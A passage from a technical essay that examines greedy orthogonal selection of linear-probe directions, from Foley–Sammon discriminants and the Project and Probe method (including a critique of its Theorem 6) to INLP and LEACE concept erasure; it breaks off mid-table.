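*On the Spectral Structure and Objective Equivalence of Orthogonal Multilabel Fisher Discriminants* (Keith-Norambuena and Bekios-Calfa, 2026) gives another reason to use perpendicular directions. Projecting onto perpendicular unit vectors limits how much noise reaches the projected numbers, which matters when the readout is a classifier that compares distances between points. This is a good reason to describe the final subspace by perpendicular unit vectors, which is possible for any subspace without changing it. It is a weaker reason to impose right angles during the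 search, since that can change which subspace the search finds.

### From Foley and Sammon to Project and Probe

The procedure goes back to Foley and Sammon (1975), in *An Optimal Set of Discriminant Vectors*. At the time, the usual way to reduce dimensions was to keep the eigenvectors of the pooled covariance matrix with the largest eigenvalues. These vectors fit the data well but ignore the labels. Foley and Sammon instead ranked vectors by how well each one separates two classes, using "discrim-values" as the counterpart of eigenvalues, and gave a recursive method for computing the vectors.

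The first vector is the discriminant direction Σ⁻¹δ. Each later one maximises Fisher's ratio of between-class to within-class variance among the directions at right angles to all the earlier ones. Liu, Cai and Niranjan (2023), in *GO-LDA*, write out the recursion, in which the second vector is proportional to

Σ⁻¹δ − c Σ⁻²δ, where c = (δᵀΣ⁻²δ) / (δᵀΣ⁻³δ).

The constant c makes the vector perpendicular to Σ⁻¹δ. The recursion can produce up to D directions, whereas ordinary discriminant analysis produces only one when there are two classes.

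The formulas use the inverse of Σ, which does not exist when a layer has more activations than the experiment has examples. *Maximum Margin Metric Learning Over Discriminative Nullspace for Person Re-identification* (Ali and Chaudhuri, 2018) describes a variant for this case, the null Foley–Sammon transform. It finds directions along which all the training examples of a class land on a single point, but not all classes land on the same point. With C classes there are exactly C − 1 such directions. Fisher's ratio is infinite along these directions, but Ali and Chaudhuri point out that the points for two classes may still be close together, so a new example may land nearer to the wrong one.

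Leiva-Murillo and Artés-Rodríguez brought information into the procedure in 2007. They wanted the projection with the most mutual information about the label, and to avoid estimating densities in k dimensions they took the sum of the single-direction informations,

I(v₁·x; y) + I(v₂·x; y) + … + I(v_k·x; y),

as a heuristic for the joint value I(Ax; y). They then maximised it one component at a time by gradient ascent. They presented the sum as an approximation, and it can err in either direction.

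*Project and Probe*, by Chen and colleagues (2023, a different group from the Chen and colleagues who derived the gradient of the information in 2012), applies the greedy procedure to the representations of large pretrained networks. The method addresses distribution shift, where an experimenter has thousands of labelled examples from one source but only a handful from the place where the classifier will be used. It uses the large dataset to find k orthogonal directions, then uses the small one to train a linear classifier on the k projected numbers. A larger k gives the classifier more room to adapt, but fitting it then takes more examples from the small dataset.

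The paper offers little argument for choosing directions at right angles. It treats the need for an orthogonal basis as clear, because the features would otherwise be redundant. The version published at ICLR in 2024 keeps the claim that orthogonality ensures each of Chen and colleagues' projected dimensions carries "unique information not present in others". An appendix to the 2023 version also contains a theorem on the information that the chosen directions carry together.

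### What the code does

The formula describes a loop over directions, but the PyTorch code that Chen and colleagues print for yes/no labels trains all the directions at the same time. It sets up one linear layer with k rows of weights, one row for each direction, and then does the following 100 times:

1. Compute k scores for every example, one from each row.
2. Measure the cross-entropy of each score against the same label, and average over rows and examples.
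3. Update the weights with one step of the AdamW optimiser, at a learning rate of 0.01.
4. Make the rows perpendicular with a QR decomposition.

The loss is an average of k separate losses, so the gradient for one row does not depend on the others. The rows affect each other only through the QR step. A QR decomposition writes a matrix as a product QR, where Q has perpendicular unit columns and R is zero below its diagonal. Applied to the transposed weights, it amounts to the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which leaves the first row unchanged and subtracts from each later row its components along the rows before it. The code then multiplies each column of Q by the matching diagonal entry of R, which restores the length the row had after the subtraction.

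The first row therefore trains just as an ordinary logistic probe would. The second follows its own gradient but is kept perpendicular to the current first row. Once the first row has converged, training the second is the same constrained problem as in the loop. The rows are ranked because Gram–Schmidt processes them in order. A symmetric method, which would adjust every row slightly to make them all perpendicular, would not rank them.

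The code can still give different directions from the formula. Training may not have converged after 100 steps, and stopping early, like penalising the weights, can leave the first row some way from the discriminant direction. The optimiser can also change the directions. At the solution of the constrained problem, the second row's gradient is usually nonzero and points along the first row. Plain gradient descent would stay at that solution because the QR step cancels the update. AdamW rescales each coordinate of the gradient separately, so its step no longer points exactly along the first row, and the QR step cancels only part of it. Chen and colleagues call the procedure projected gradient descent, but the name would be exact only if they used plain gradient descent.

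### What a new direction adds

Let A contain the directions chosen so far. By the chain rule, adding a direction v gives

I(Ax, v·x; y) = I(Ax; y) + I(v·x; y | Ax).

The first term on the right is already fixed, so the exact greedy rule picks the v with the highest conditional mutual information. *Dimension Reduction by Mutual Information Feature Extraction* (2012) sets this quantity as the target for each new direction after the first.

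To compare it with the score that orthogonal selection uses, apply the chain rule to the information that v·x has about the pair (y, Ax), in both orders. Rearranging gives

I(v·x; y | Ax) = I(v·x; y) − I(v·x; Ax) + I(v·x; Ax | y).

The first term is the candidate's information about the label on its own. The second is its overlap with the earlier projections across all inputs, and the third is the overlap that remains among inputs of the same class. Orthogonal selection tries to maximise the first term and ignores the other two, on the assumption that the right angle accounts for them. Chen and colleagues write out the same terms in their appendix and call their projection step "oblivious" to these overlaps.

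The overlap terms depend on how the projections vary together, which the angle between the directions does not determine by itself. Within a class, the projections on v and v_j have covariance vᵀΣv_j. If the activations vary equally in all directions, so that Σ = σ²I, this equals σ² v·v_j, and perpendicular directions are uncorrelated. Perpendicular directions can be strongly correlated when the activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Whitening the activations first, so that Σ becomes the identity, would make directions uncorrelated exactly when they are perpendicular, but Project and Probe does not do this.

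If the projections are independent within each class, the third term of the decomposition is zero, so the sum of the single-direction informations can overestimate the joint information but not underestimate it. If they are independent over all inputs, the second term is zero, and the sum can only underestimate it. This happens with the two coin flips from the start of the report, where the sum is zero but the flips together carry a full bit.

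### Redundancy and synergy in the two-coordinate example

In the two-coordinate example, the class means differ by (2, 0), both activations have variance 1 within each class, and their covariance is 0.6. The table gives every term of the decomposition, in bits, for four pairs of directions.

| First direction | Second direction | Second alone | Overlap, all inputs | Overlap, within class | Second adds |
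|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.6) | (0.6, 1), at right angles | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0 |
| (1, −0.6) | (0, 1), uncorrelated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1), at right angles | 0 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| (1, 0) | (−0.6, 1), uncorrelated | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.15 |

Greedy orthogonal selection starts with the discriminant direction (1, −0.6), which carries all 0.64 bits of label information in the representation. In two dimensions, the only direction at right angles to it is (0.6, 1), so the Foley–Sammon formula selects that one next. This second direction separates the classes by 0.83 standard deviations and carries 0.12 bits on its own, enough for a probe on it to be right 66% of the time. But it adds no label information to the first, even though the two are perpendicular. Within each class, the two projections have a correlation of 0.33, which accounts for all of the second direction's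 separation, since 0.33 times the first direction's separation of 2.5 is 0.83.

The opposite mistake occurs when the first direction is (1, 0). The direction at right angles to it, (0, 1), carries no label information alone but adds 0.15 bits by predicting part of the noise in the first projection. This synergy comes from the third term of the decomposition. A score that added information about the label and subtracted overlap with earlier directions, but omitted the third term, would rate (0, 1) at −0.17 bits.

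Many researchers choose the difference of means, here (1, 0), as their first direction, and a heavily penalised logistic regression gives almost the same one, although a search that fitted the first direction perfectly would start elsewhere. Every direction v at right angles to δ has v·δ = 0, so the class means coincide along it. In the shared-covariance Gaussian model, each such direction carries zero bits about the label on its own, however many dimensions there are, so an orthogonal search that scores directions singly can find no more label information. The loss could be large, because the covariance-corrected direction classified new examples much better than the difference of means in all six cases that Sadeghi and Becker studied.

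### Uncorrelated directions as a repair

The obvious repair is to replace the right angle with the condition that the new projection be uncorrelated with the earlier ones:

vᵀΣv_j = 0 for every j < i.

Two directions v and w are covariance-orthogonal if vᵀΣw = 0. When w is the discriminant direction Σ⁻¹δ, Σw = δ, so the condition becomes vᵀδ = 0. Every remaining candidate therefore has zero separation, and for two Gaussian classes with the same covariance, the search correctly finds nothing more. In the example, the second direction becomes (0, 1), which has zero separation and adds no label information.

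In this model the new condition does more than remove redundancy. Subtracting some combination of the earlier directions from a candidate does not change the subspace they span together, and the right combination makes the candidate uncorrelated with all of them. Restricting the search to uncorrelated candidates therefore rules out no subspace. For these candidates the squared separations add up:

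(joint separation)² = (separation using A)² + d(v)².

With two classes, greater separation always means more information, so the candidate with the highest score alone also adds the most. The search therefore makes the same choice as the exact greedy rule, even after a bad start. The direction uncorrelated with (1, 0) is (−0.6, 1), which has a separation of 1.5 and raises the combined separation from 2 to 2.5, since 2² + 1.5² = 2.5². The search can find this direction because its score is above zero, whereas (0, 1) scored zero. The direction carries 0.32 bits alone but adds only 0.15, because information, unlike squared separation, does not sum across uncorrelated directions.

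Statisticians have known the uncorrelated version for decades. *Canonical Correlation Analysis (CCA) Based Multi-View Learning* (2019) sets it out as a recursion like that of Foley and Sammon, with the covariance condition in place of the right angle. There is no need to run the recursion, because Jin et al. (2001), in *A theorem on the uncorrelated optimal discriminant vectors*, proved that the ordinary discriminant vectors are already equivalent to the uncorrelated ones. For C classes, C − 1 of them lose no discriminant information in Fisher's sense. (Some versions use the covariance of all the data instead of the covariance within classes. After the discriminant direction both give the same condition, since multiplying w by either matrix gives a multiple of δ. After other directions they can differ.)

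Lu, Yang and Xu (2003) compared the two sets of vectors in *Discussion about Foley-Sammon optimal discriminant vector*. Each Foley–Sammon vector has a Fisher ratio at least as high as that of the corresponding uncorrelated vector, so it is at least as good when used alone. How well a whole set classifies also depends on the correlations between its features, and the Foley–Sammon set is comparable to the uncorrelated one when most of those correlations are small. In the top two rows of the table, for example, one direction carries 0.12 bits alone and the other carries none, but both add the same amount. *What's wrong with Fisher criterion?*, by Yang, Yang and Zhang, describes an experiment whose result seemed to contradict Fisher's ratio. It also concludes that the ratio is not an absolute criterion and has to be considered together with the correlations.

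Liu and colleagues argue for perpendicular directions and extend the Foley–Sammon recursion to more than two classes. They object that the later directions of ordinary discriminant analysis are neither perpendicular nor the best separators, a drawback they believe the literature overlooked for decades. This is not a drawback in the shared-covariance Gaussian model, because the C − 1 ordinary directions together keep all the label information, however well the second one separates the classes alone. Liu and colleagues report higher accuracy than ordinary discriminant analysis on a range of benchmarks, and their method can extract more than C − 1 directions. If the extra directions help, it is probably because real classes differ in shape or the covariance was poorly estimated.

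The main practical drawback of the repair is that it requires estimating covariances. A large layer has millions of them, so directions that are uncorrelated in the training data may be correlated in new data. Keeping directions at right angles avoids this error because it requires no covariance estimate.

Being uncorrelated is also a weaker condition than being independent. In the earlier example where the label depends on the sign of x₁x₂, the two activations are uncorrelated, and scoring such directions one at a time gives no reason to choose the second after the first. With more than two classes, separation also no longer determines information, as the example with one distant class showed.

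A QR decomposition applied after the search can still make the vectors perpendicular. It changes the basis but not the subspace, so the information stays the same. *Null Space Analysis for Class-Specific Discriminant Learning* (Raitoharju and Iosifidis, 2019) includes this as an optional last step in an algorithm for telling one class from everything else.

### When greedy selection has a guarantee

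Even a search that uses the exact rule and picks by conditional information can go wrong by committing too early. Suppose we add to the two coin flips a and b a third feature c that agrees with the label 60% of the time. The greedy search picks c first, gaining 0.03 bits. Given c, neither coin alone adds any information, so the pair it chooses carries only 0.03 bits, while a and b together carry 1 bit. Checking every set would avoid this, but *Variational Information Maximization for Feature Selection* (2016) notes that choosing the best set from a list of features is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in all cases.

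The coins fail because b is worth more after a than before. Greedy selection is safe when the opposite holds and a feature's contribution can only shrink as the set grows. Functions with this property of diminishing returns are called submodular. *Learning and Optimization with Submodular Functions* (2015) derives a sufficient condition for information about a label. The gain from adding feature x_m to a set S is

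H(x_m | x_S) − H(x_m | x_S, y).

If the features are independent given the label, the second term equals H(x_m | y) and does not depend on S. The first term cannot increase as S grows, so the gain cannot increase either. *Probably Approximately Correct Greedy Maximization with Efficient Bounds on Information Gain* (2016) credits this result to Krause and Guestrin (2005).

Under that condition, k greedy picks carry at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the information in the best set of k. *Who gets the information?* (2026) states this in a theorem on selecting features for several labels at once. At any stage, adding the whole best set would close the gap between the information in the current picks and the information in the best set. Because returns diminish, at least one of the best set's k members would close at least 1/k of that gap on its own, and the greedy pick closes at least as much.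 After k picks, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap, which is always below 1/e.

The guarantee assumes that the algorithm knows the gains exactly. *Probably Approximately Correct Greedy Maximization* allows an error of up to ε₁ in each comparison, which lowers the final guarantee by kε₁. *Greedy Modality Selection via Approximate Submodular Maximization* (2022) relaxes the independence condition instead. If the conditional dependence between features is at most ε, the guarantee weakens by qε, where q is the number of picks. In the two-coordinate example, the activations share 0.32 bits within each class, so the error term for two picks is 0.64 bits. The pair carries only that much label information, so the guarantee doesn't ensure that the picks carry any.

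A search over all directions does not meet the condition either, since two nearly parallel directions have nearly the same projection within every class. In the shared-covariance Gaussian model, the eigenvectors of Σ do meet it, because they are perpendicular and their projections are uncorrelated within each class. In the example they are (1, −1) and (1, 1). The second carries 0.20 bits alone and adds 0.08 after the first, so its contribution shrinks, as the theorem requires. But the 63% guarantee is relative to the best k eigenvectors. The best eigenvector carries 0.56 bits and the discriminant direction carries 0.64. The difference could be much greater in a large layer whose discriminant direction is spread over hundreds of eigenvectors.

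People use the method even without a proof. *Learning to Maximize Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2023) uses a greedy rule to choose the next feature separately for each input, based on the values seen so far. The paper notes that the known guarantee for this rule needs specific assumptions about the data, and reports good results on many real datasets without them.

### Info-Greedy Sensing

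Braun, Pokutta and Xie (2014), in *Info-Greedy Sequential Adaptive Compressed Sensing*, study a related problem in which the exact greedy rule sometimes has a simple solution. They want to reconstruct an unknown signal x from a few noisy projections, so they choose each new direction to maximise the mutual information between its measurement and the signal, given all the earlier measurements. There is no label, so all variation in x counts as information.

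If the signal is Gaussian with covariance Σ and the noise has variance σ² in every direction, a measurement along a unit vector v gives

½ ln(1 + vᵀΣv / σ²)

nats. The best first choice is therefore the eigenvector of Σ with the largest eigenvalue. Measuring along it lowers the remaining variance in that direction from λ to λσ²/(λ + σ²) and leaves the variance along the other eigenvectors unchanged. The algorithm then moves to whichever eigenvector now has the most variance left, and measures the same one again if the noise has left enough uncertainty there. Nobody has to impose right angles, because the eigenvectors already have them.

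For a Gaussian signal, the greedy method also chooses the same directions as a batch method that picks them all in advance. Each measurement result changes the estimate of the signal but not its remaining covariance, so waiting for the result does not help if Σ is correct. When Braun and colleagues gave both methods a wrong covariance matrix for a 500-dimensional signal, the greedy method recovered the signal more accurately from 20 measurements because it updated the matrix as it went along. A probe cannot benefit from such updates because it applies the same directions to every input.

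For other signals the results are weaker. If only one of a signal's n entries is non-zero, repeatedly measuring the sum over half of the remaining entries is exactly greedy. With k non-zero entries, a version of this bisection gains at least 1 − log k / log n bits per measurement on average, or 0.67 bits when 10 of 1,000 entries are non-zero. A representation with several classes looks like a mixture of Gaussians, for which the information has no closed form. Braun and colleagues use gradient ascent instead, and note that the problem for each new direction is generally not convex.

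These eigenvectors make poor probe directions. In the two-coordinate example, the direction of greatest overall variance is about (0.91, 0.42). It carries 0.32 bits about the label, half as much as the discriminant direction, because much of the variance along it is unrelated to the classes.

Probing more closely resembles the case where coloured noise, with its own covariance matrix Σ_w, is added to the signal before the measurement. The information then depends on the ratio vᵀΣv / vᵀΣ_w v, which has the same form as Fisher's ratio, with the variation within classes as the noise. The greedy choice is the leading eigenvector of Σ_w⁻¹Σ. The eigenvectors of that matrix are uncorrelated under both covariances but generally not at right angles.

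## Does greedy selection maximise the information? The proof examined

In an appendix to *Project and Probe*, Chen and colleagues state a theorem that would justify greedy orthogonal selection. Under two assumptions about the classes, the directions this method finds would come close to maximising the information they jointly carry about the label. The proof is invalid because three of its steps fail on small examples. One of the assumptions also makes the guarantee true of any set of directions, even a random one. The part of the result that still holds is mostly about the first direction, and it has a much shorter proof.

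### The theorem

The version that Chen and colleagues presented as a spotlight poster at ICLR in 2024 has the same theorem and proof as the 2023 preprint, so the problems below apply to both. Theorem 6, as they number it, concerns a yes/no label and k directions. It assumes the following:

- **Sub-Gaussian classes.** Along any direction, the tails of each class are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, where log σ is at most of order 1/k².
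- **Small divergence.** Along every direction v, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two classes is O(1/k). That is, it never exceeds c/k, for some constant c that does not depend on k.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how different two densities p₀ and p₁ are. If m is their average, it equals

½ KL(p₀‖m) + ½ KL(p₁‖m),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In bits, it runs from 0 for identical densities to 1 for densities that do not overlap.

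According to the theorem, greedy orthogonal selection maximises a lower bound on I(Ax; y) over all matrices A with k orthonormal rows, and this bound is within a constant, O(1), of the true value.

### The argument

The proof has five steps:

1. **Split off one direction.** Let A consist of the rows of A′ and one more row v at right angles to them. Then I(Ax; y) = I(A′x; y) + I(v·x; y) − G, where G = I(v·x; A′x) − I(v·x; A′x | y). G is the overlap between the new projection and the earlier ones across all inputs, minus their overlap within a class.
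2. **Bound the overlap term.** The two assumptions are supposed to keep G below a quantity of order 1/k.
3. **Sum over directions.** Splitting off the remaining rows in the same way gives k errors of order 1/k, which add up to a constant. Therefore I(Ax; y) ≥ I(v₁·x; y) + … + I(v_k·x; y) − O(1).
4. **Find the set with the largest sum.** Chen and colleagues argue that this set must contain the best single direction, v\*. They remove v\* from the space and apply the same argument to what is left, which gives the greedy order.
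5. **Replace information with loss.** They treat the direction with the most information as the direction with the lowest loss, which is the one their algorithm looks for.

The equation for splitting off a direction is the chain rule and is correct. The other steps and the assumption of small divergence need checking.

### The divergence is the information

For a balanced label, the Jensen–Shannon divergence along a direction is exactly the information that the direction carries about the label. By Bayes' rule,

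I(v·x; y) = E[log₂ (p(v·x | y) / p(v·x))].

With equally common classes, the density p(v·x) in the denominator is the average m. The mean of the logarithm over "no" inputs is then KL(p₀‖m), the mean over "yes" inputs is KL(p₁‖m), and half of each gives the divergence. (For an unbalanced label, the information is at most twice the divergence, which changes only the constants below.)

The theorem therefore assumes that no direction carries more than c/k bits. The separate informations of any k directions then sum to at most c, and since mutual information is never negative,

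I(Ax; y) ≥ 0 ≥ I(v₁·x; y) + … + I(v_k·x; y) − c.

The proof aims to establish this inequality, with c as the constant, by summing over directions. But the inequality can be proved in one line, and it holds for every A, including one chosen at random. The theorem allows an error as large as the quantity it is meant to estimate.

The guarantee is weak even without this assumption. A yes/no label has at most one bit of entropy, so the label information in any projection is within one bit of the maximum. A guarantee "to within a constant" would be useful only if the constant were well below one bit, and the theorem gives no value for it.

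The assumption is also hard to satisfy when the representation carries much label information. In the shared-covariance Gaussian model, the discriminant direction carries all the label information in the representation, so the whole representation carries at most c/k bits. With c = 1 and k = 10 directions, this limit is 0.1 bits, and the best probe would be right only about 65% of the time.

Chen and colleagues' own classifiers do far better. On a dataset of medical images, their method correctly classified 94.5% of test images from the source distribution. The method fits a linear classifier to linear projections, so the final score depends on one direction. If the two labels were equally common, that direction carries at least 0.69 bits, by the conversion from accuracy to bits given earlier. At k = 1,024, the largest number of directions they tried, a direction carrying 0.69 bits satisfies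 the assumption only if c is over 700.

The divergence along a direction depends on the data and not on k, which the experimenter chooses. Increasing k for a given representation therefore does not make the best direction less informative, so if any direction carries information, the assumption must fail for large enough k.

Chen and colleagues include the assumption because their search might otherwise pick two redundant directions when the best set contains only one of them. But the assumption prevents this only by ruling out all informative directions.

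### The bound on the overlap

The bound on G relies on differential entropy, the version of entropy for continuous quantities. For a Gaussian with standard deviation s, it is

½ log₂(2πe s²) = 2.05 + log₂ s bits.

A Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with its variance, so the entropy of a sub-Gaussian projection is at most 2.05 + log₂ σ. Chen and colleagues derive this bound correctly but then treat it as having the same order as log σ, which drops the 2.05. A standard normal activation has σ = 1, so the bound without the constant would put its entropy at zero or below, when it is 2.05 bits. The entropy of k independent standard normal activations is 2.05k bits, whereas the lemma gives O(1/k).

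The proof then claims that

G ≤ H(Ax | y) + H(v·x).

The proof gets here by dropping three other entropies that are subtracted, which is valid if they are positive. But these are differential entropies, which can be negative, unlike the entropy of a label. The differential entropy of a Gaussian is negative whenever its standard deviation is below 0.24.

The two-coordinate example shows both problems. If A′ is the discriminant direction (1, −0.6) and v is the perpendicular direction (0.6, 1), both scaled to length 1, the right-hand side is 3.77 + 2.47 = 6.2 bits. G is only 0.12 bits, so the bound is true but useless. Halving every activation changes no mutual information, so G stays at 0.12 bits, but each of the three projected dimensions on the right loses one bit. After three halvings the right-hand side is −2.8 bits, and the inequality is false.

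Rescaling does not fix the argument in general. At a scale where the dropped entropies are positive, the constant makes the bound far too large, and at a small enough scale the inequality fails. With unit variances and the constant restored, the bound when adding the i-th direction is about 2.05(i + 1) bits. The nine bounds needed for ten directions total 129 bits, although each G is at most I(v·x; y), so it cannot exceed one bit.

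The proof also has a smaller gap, which is easy to close. To bound H(v·x), Chen and colleagues need the Kullback–Leibler divergences between the two classes to be small, but they assume only that the Jensen–Shannon divergence is small. The Kullback–Leibler divergences can be infinite even when the Jensen–Shannon divergence is tiny. For a balanced label, they could instead have used the exact identity that H(v·x) equals the average entropy within a class plus the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

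They add that for log-concave classes, which include Gaussians, the maximum joint information equals the maximum sum minus a term of exactly constant order. This cannot be right as stated. If the two classes are identical Gaussians, the maximum joint information and the maximum sum are both zero, so the term is also zero.

### The best direction need not belong to the best set

If we grant the inequality, the remaining question is whether greedy selection maximises the sum of the separate informations. Chen and colleagues argue by contradiction that it does. If the set with the largest sum did not contain v\*, they could subtract the component along v\* from each of its rows, keep the k − 1 most informative of the resulting rows, and add v\*. They assert that the new set would have a larger sum.

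In the two-coordinate example it can have a smaller one. A unit vector at angle θ to the first axis separates the classes by

d(θ) = 2 cos θ / √(1 + 0.6 sin 2θ)

standard deviations, and the formula I(d) from the section on the single most informative direction turns this into bits. The discriminant direction lies at −31°. The table compares the greedy pair with a perpendicular pair turned about nine degrees further.

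| Pair of directions | Separations | Separate informations | Sum | Joint information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −31° and 59° (greedy) | 2.50 and 0.83 | 0.637 and 0.115 bits | 0.752 bits | 0.637 bits |
| −40° and 50° | 2.40 and 1.02 | 0.608 and 0.166 bits | 0.774 bits | 0.637 bits |

An earlier section gave the first sum as 0.76 because it added rounded figures. Applying the replacement recipe to the second pair turns both of its rows into multiples of the 59° direction. Keeping one and adding v\* gives the greedy pair, so the recipe lowers the sum from 0.774 to 0.752 bits. The mistake is to assume that a row keeps its information when its component along v\* is removed. With more directions, the altered rows are also usually no longer at right angles to each other, so the new set may not be permitted.

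The example is typical, and a greedy pair rarely has the largest sum. Suppose we rotate the pair by a small angle within its own plane. The first direction maximises the information, so rotating it loses almost none. The second maximises it only among directions orthogonal to the first, so it usually gains information in proportion to the angle if we rotate the pair the right way.

The difference can be much larger than 0.02 bits. Suppose ten activations are almost exact copies of a single number that carries 0.05 bits about the label, each with a little independent noise, and the other activations are irrelevant. The coordinate axes of the ten activations are at right angles, and the information along each adds up to 0.5 bits. The most informative direction is the sum of the ten activations, which carries 0.05 bits. In any direction at right angles to it, the copies cancel and leave only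 noise, so the greedy total is 0.05 bits, a tenth of the total for the axes. Here k = 10, and no direction carries more than 0.5/k bits. The same example with k copies carrying 0.5/k bits each meets the theorem's assumption of small divergence for every k, and shrinking the activations meets its other assumption. The greedy solution therefore need not maximise the theorem's lower bound, even when the theorem's assumptions hold.

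In this example, the greedy directions and the axes carry the same joint information, 0.05 bits. The axes have a higher sum only because the sum counts the same information ten times. In the two-coordinate example, both pairs of directions span the same plane, so they also carry the same joint information. These examples refute the proof, but they do not show that greedy selection picks a poor set.

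### From information to loss

The last step of the proof has a gap that lets the procedure pick a poor set. Chen and colleagues justify the step by citing Petridis and Perantonis for the claim that the direction with the most information about the label also has the lowest error. But the earlier example, in which a projection with 9% error carries less information than one with 10% error, shows that this claim is not true in general. Theorem 6 also omits the conditions on the classes that Petridis and Perantonis's result requires.

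The algorithm also substitutes the loss of a linear readout for the best possible error, and this loss can be high even when that error is low. In the earlier example, the classes differ in the mean of x₁ and in the spread, but not the mean, of x₂. Suppose the layer also has several thousand activations of pure noise. The search picks x₁ first, which carries 0.16 bits. The class means are equal along every direction at right angles to x₁, so no linear readout of these directions can beat guessing, and they all have the same lowest loss. The second choice is therefore arbitrary, and in a large layer the chosen direction will almost certainly contain little of x₂. The two chosen directions together then carry little more than 0.16 bits, whereas x₁ and x₂ would carry at least 0.63.

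In the proof, the search also limits the length of v to 1. This limit acts as a kind of penalty on the weights and can turn the result away from the discriminant direction. In the two-coordinate example, the unrestricted solution (3.125, −1.875) has length 3.6, so the limit would pull it towards the difference of means. The printed code has no such limit, but its weight decay has a similar effect.

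### What remains proved

In the shared-covariance Gaussian model with two classes, greedy orthogonal selection maximises the joint information for every k, with no error term. The discriminant direction alone keeps all the label information, and an unpenalised logistic fit with unlimited data finds it first. Any set of directions that includes it therefore carries I(x; y) bits, the most any projection can carry. Chen and colleagues cite Theorem 6 in proving that the first direction is the discriminant direction, but this can be proved without the theorem.

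A second result requires no assumption about the shape of the classes. The best linear probe for a yes/no label uses only one direction, and the first step of the search finds it. On data like the training data, the greedy set therefore keeps all the information that a linear readout can use. Ravfogel makes the same point about accuracy on the forum LessWrong, where he writes that projecting the representation onto the direction of a fully trained linear classifier leaves the classifier's accuracy unchanged.

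Both results depend only on the first direction, so they would still hold if the experimenter drew the others at random. The later steps are also right in one case, when the shared covariance is isotropic. Orthogonal directions are then uncorrelated, so the search makes the same choices as the exact greedy rule even after a poor start. After a good start, there is little information left to find.

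Researchers trying to erase a concept from a representation ran into the same difficulty. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear classifier, removes its direction from the representation, and repeats. Greedy orthogonal selection uses the same loop but keeps the removed directions instead of what is left. Ravfogel recounts that a later paper on concept erasure began as an attempt to prove this method optimal, and that the claim turned out to be false for classification but true for certain other objectives. The space orthogonal to the classifier's direction can still encode the concept. In the two-coordinate example, removing (1, −0.6) leaves a direction that classifies 66% of inputs correctly, whereas removing the difference of means, (2, 0), leaves nothing a linear readout can use.

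The guarantees for greedy feature selection do not fill the gap in the proof, because they do not apply to Project and Probe even where their conditions hold. The rule described in *Variational Information Maximization for Feature Selection* scores each candidate by the information in the enlarged set, I(Ax, v·x; y), whereas Project and Probe scores v·x alone.

Greedy orthogonal selection is still a reasonable heuristic, since each step is easy to solve and needs no covariance estimate. Chen and colleagues' main argument for it also does not depend on Theorem 6. They bound the classifier's error on new data by how much of the best new classifier lies outside the chosen subspace, plus a term that grows with the number of directions. This bound applies to any subspace chosen in advance, whether or not it maximises the information about the original labels.

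## What the number of orthogonal directions does and does not measure

An experimenter can count the orthogonal directions that predict a label by finding them one at a time until no remaining direction predicts it. This count, often in the dozens, doesn't measure how many dimensions a network uses for a concept, although several research groups have interpreted it that way. Removing one well-chosen direction is enough to stop every linear probe from predicting a yes/no label, and a change of coordinates that loses no information can change the count. The count depends on the concept, but also on how unevenly the representations vary across directions, how the probe is trained and when the search stops.

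### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the erasure loop mentioned in the previous section, to remove information such as gender from a representation. For a yes/no label, each round trains a linear classifier with weights w and replaces every x with

x − (w·x / w·w) w,

so that the classifier gives every input the same score. The rounds stop when no new classifier does better than guessing the most common class.

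They argue that one removal is not enough because several directions may each capture part of the relation between the representation and the label. After 35 rounds of removal on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated words from female-associated ones had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer could still do it with 85% accuracy. On short biographies, they used 100 rounds for word counts, 150 for averaged word vectors and 300 for BERT.

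They also compared ten INLP rounds with removing ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between "he" and "she". A linear classifier was 80.7% accurate after the hand-picked removals and 54.4% accurate after the INLP rounds. They concluded that the gender subspace is "spanned by dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions".

Later work drew further conclusions from the count. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, and used the number of rounds of removal as a proxy for the dimension of a feature's subspace. *Refit the Probe* reports the number of directions removed before probes fall to chance, which was 23 for parity in one small model. In 12 of its 16 combinations of task and model, the search reached its limit of 100 directions before probes fell to chance,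 and the paper takes this as a sign that wider networks hold the information more redundantly.

The most ambitious interpretation of such a count is in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026), which concludes that the models represent motion in a distributed, high-dimensional form and not as a few compact variables. The researchers trained probes to predict which way a ball moves, then repeatedly removed the directions the probes used and trained new probes. They counted roughly 40–50 directions about a third of the way through the network and up to 80 near the output. For probes that told physically possible videos from impossible ones, they counted about 20.

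### Why one direction is enough

Making the two class means equal prevents any linear probe from doing better, on a convex loss such as cross-entropy, than a probe that ignores the input. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves this and its converse. If the means are equal, any linear score w·x + b has the same average in both classes. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss within each class is at least the loss at that average score, so a probe that always gave the average score would do at least as well. If the means differ, adding a small weight along their difference to the best constant probe lowers the cross-entropy.

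The two class means differ by a single vector, δ, so any linear edit that sends δ to zero makes them equal. Removing one direction is enough, regardless of the shape of the classes or the number of activations in the layer. With C classes, removing C − 1 directions is enough.

The simplest such edit is mean projection, from Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. It uses the INLP formula with δ in place of w. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the smallest change, in mean squared distance, of any affine edit that equalises the means. For a yes/no label its formula reduces to

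x − (w·(x − μ) / w·δ) δ,

where w is the discriminant direction and μ is the overall mean. LEACE measures each input's position along the best direction for classifying, but makes its correction along the difference of means. INLP measures and corrects along w, which usually leaves part of δ behind.

The two-coordinate example, with δ = (2, 0) and w parallel to (1, −0.6), shows the difference. Each edit in the table keeps the overall mean fixed, and separation is in standard deviations.

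| Edit | Directions removed | Separation left | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | 1 | 0.83 | 1.21 |
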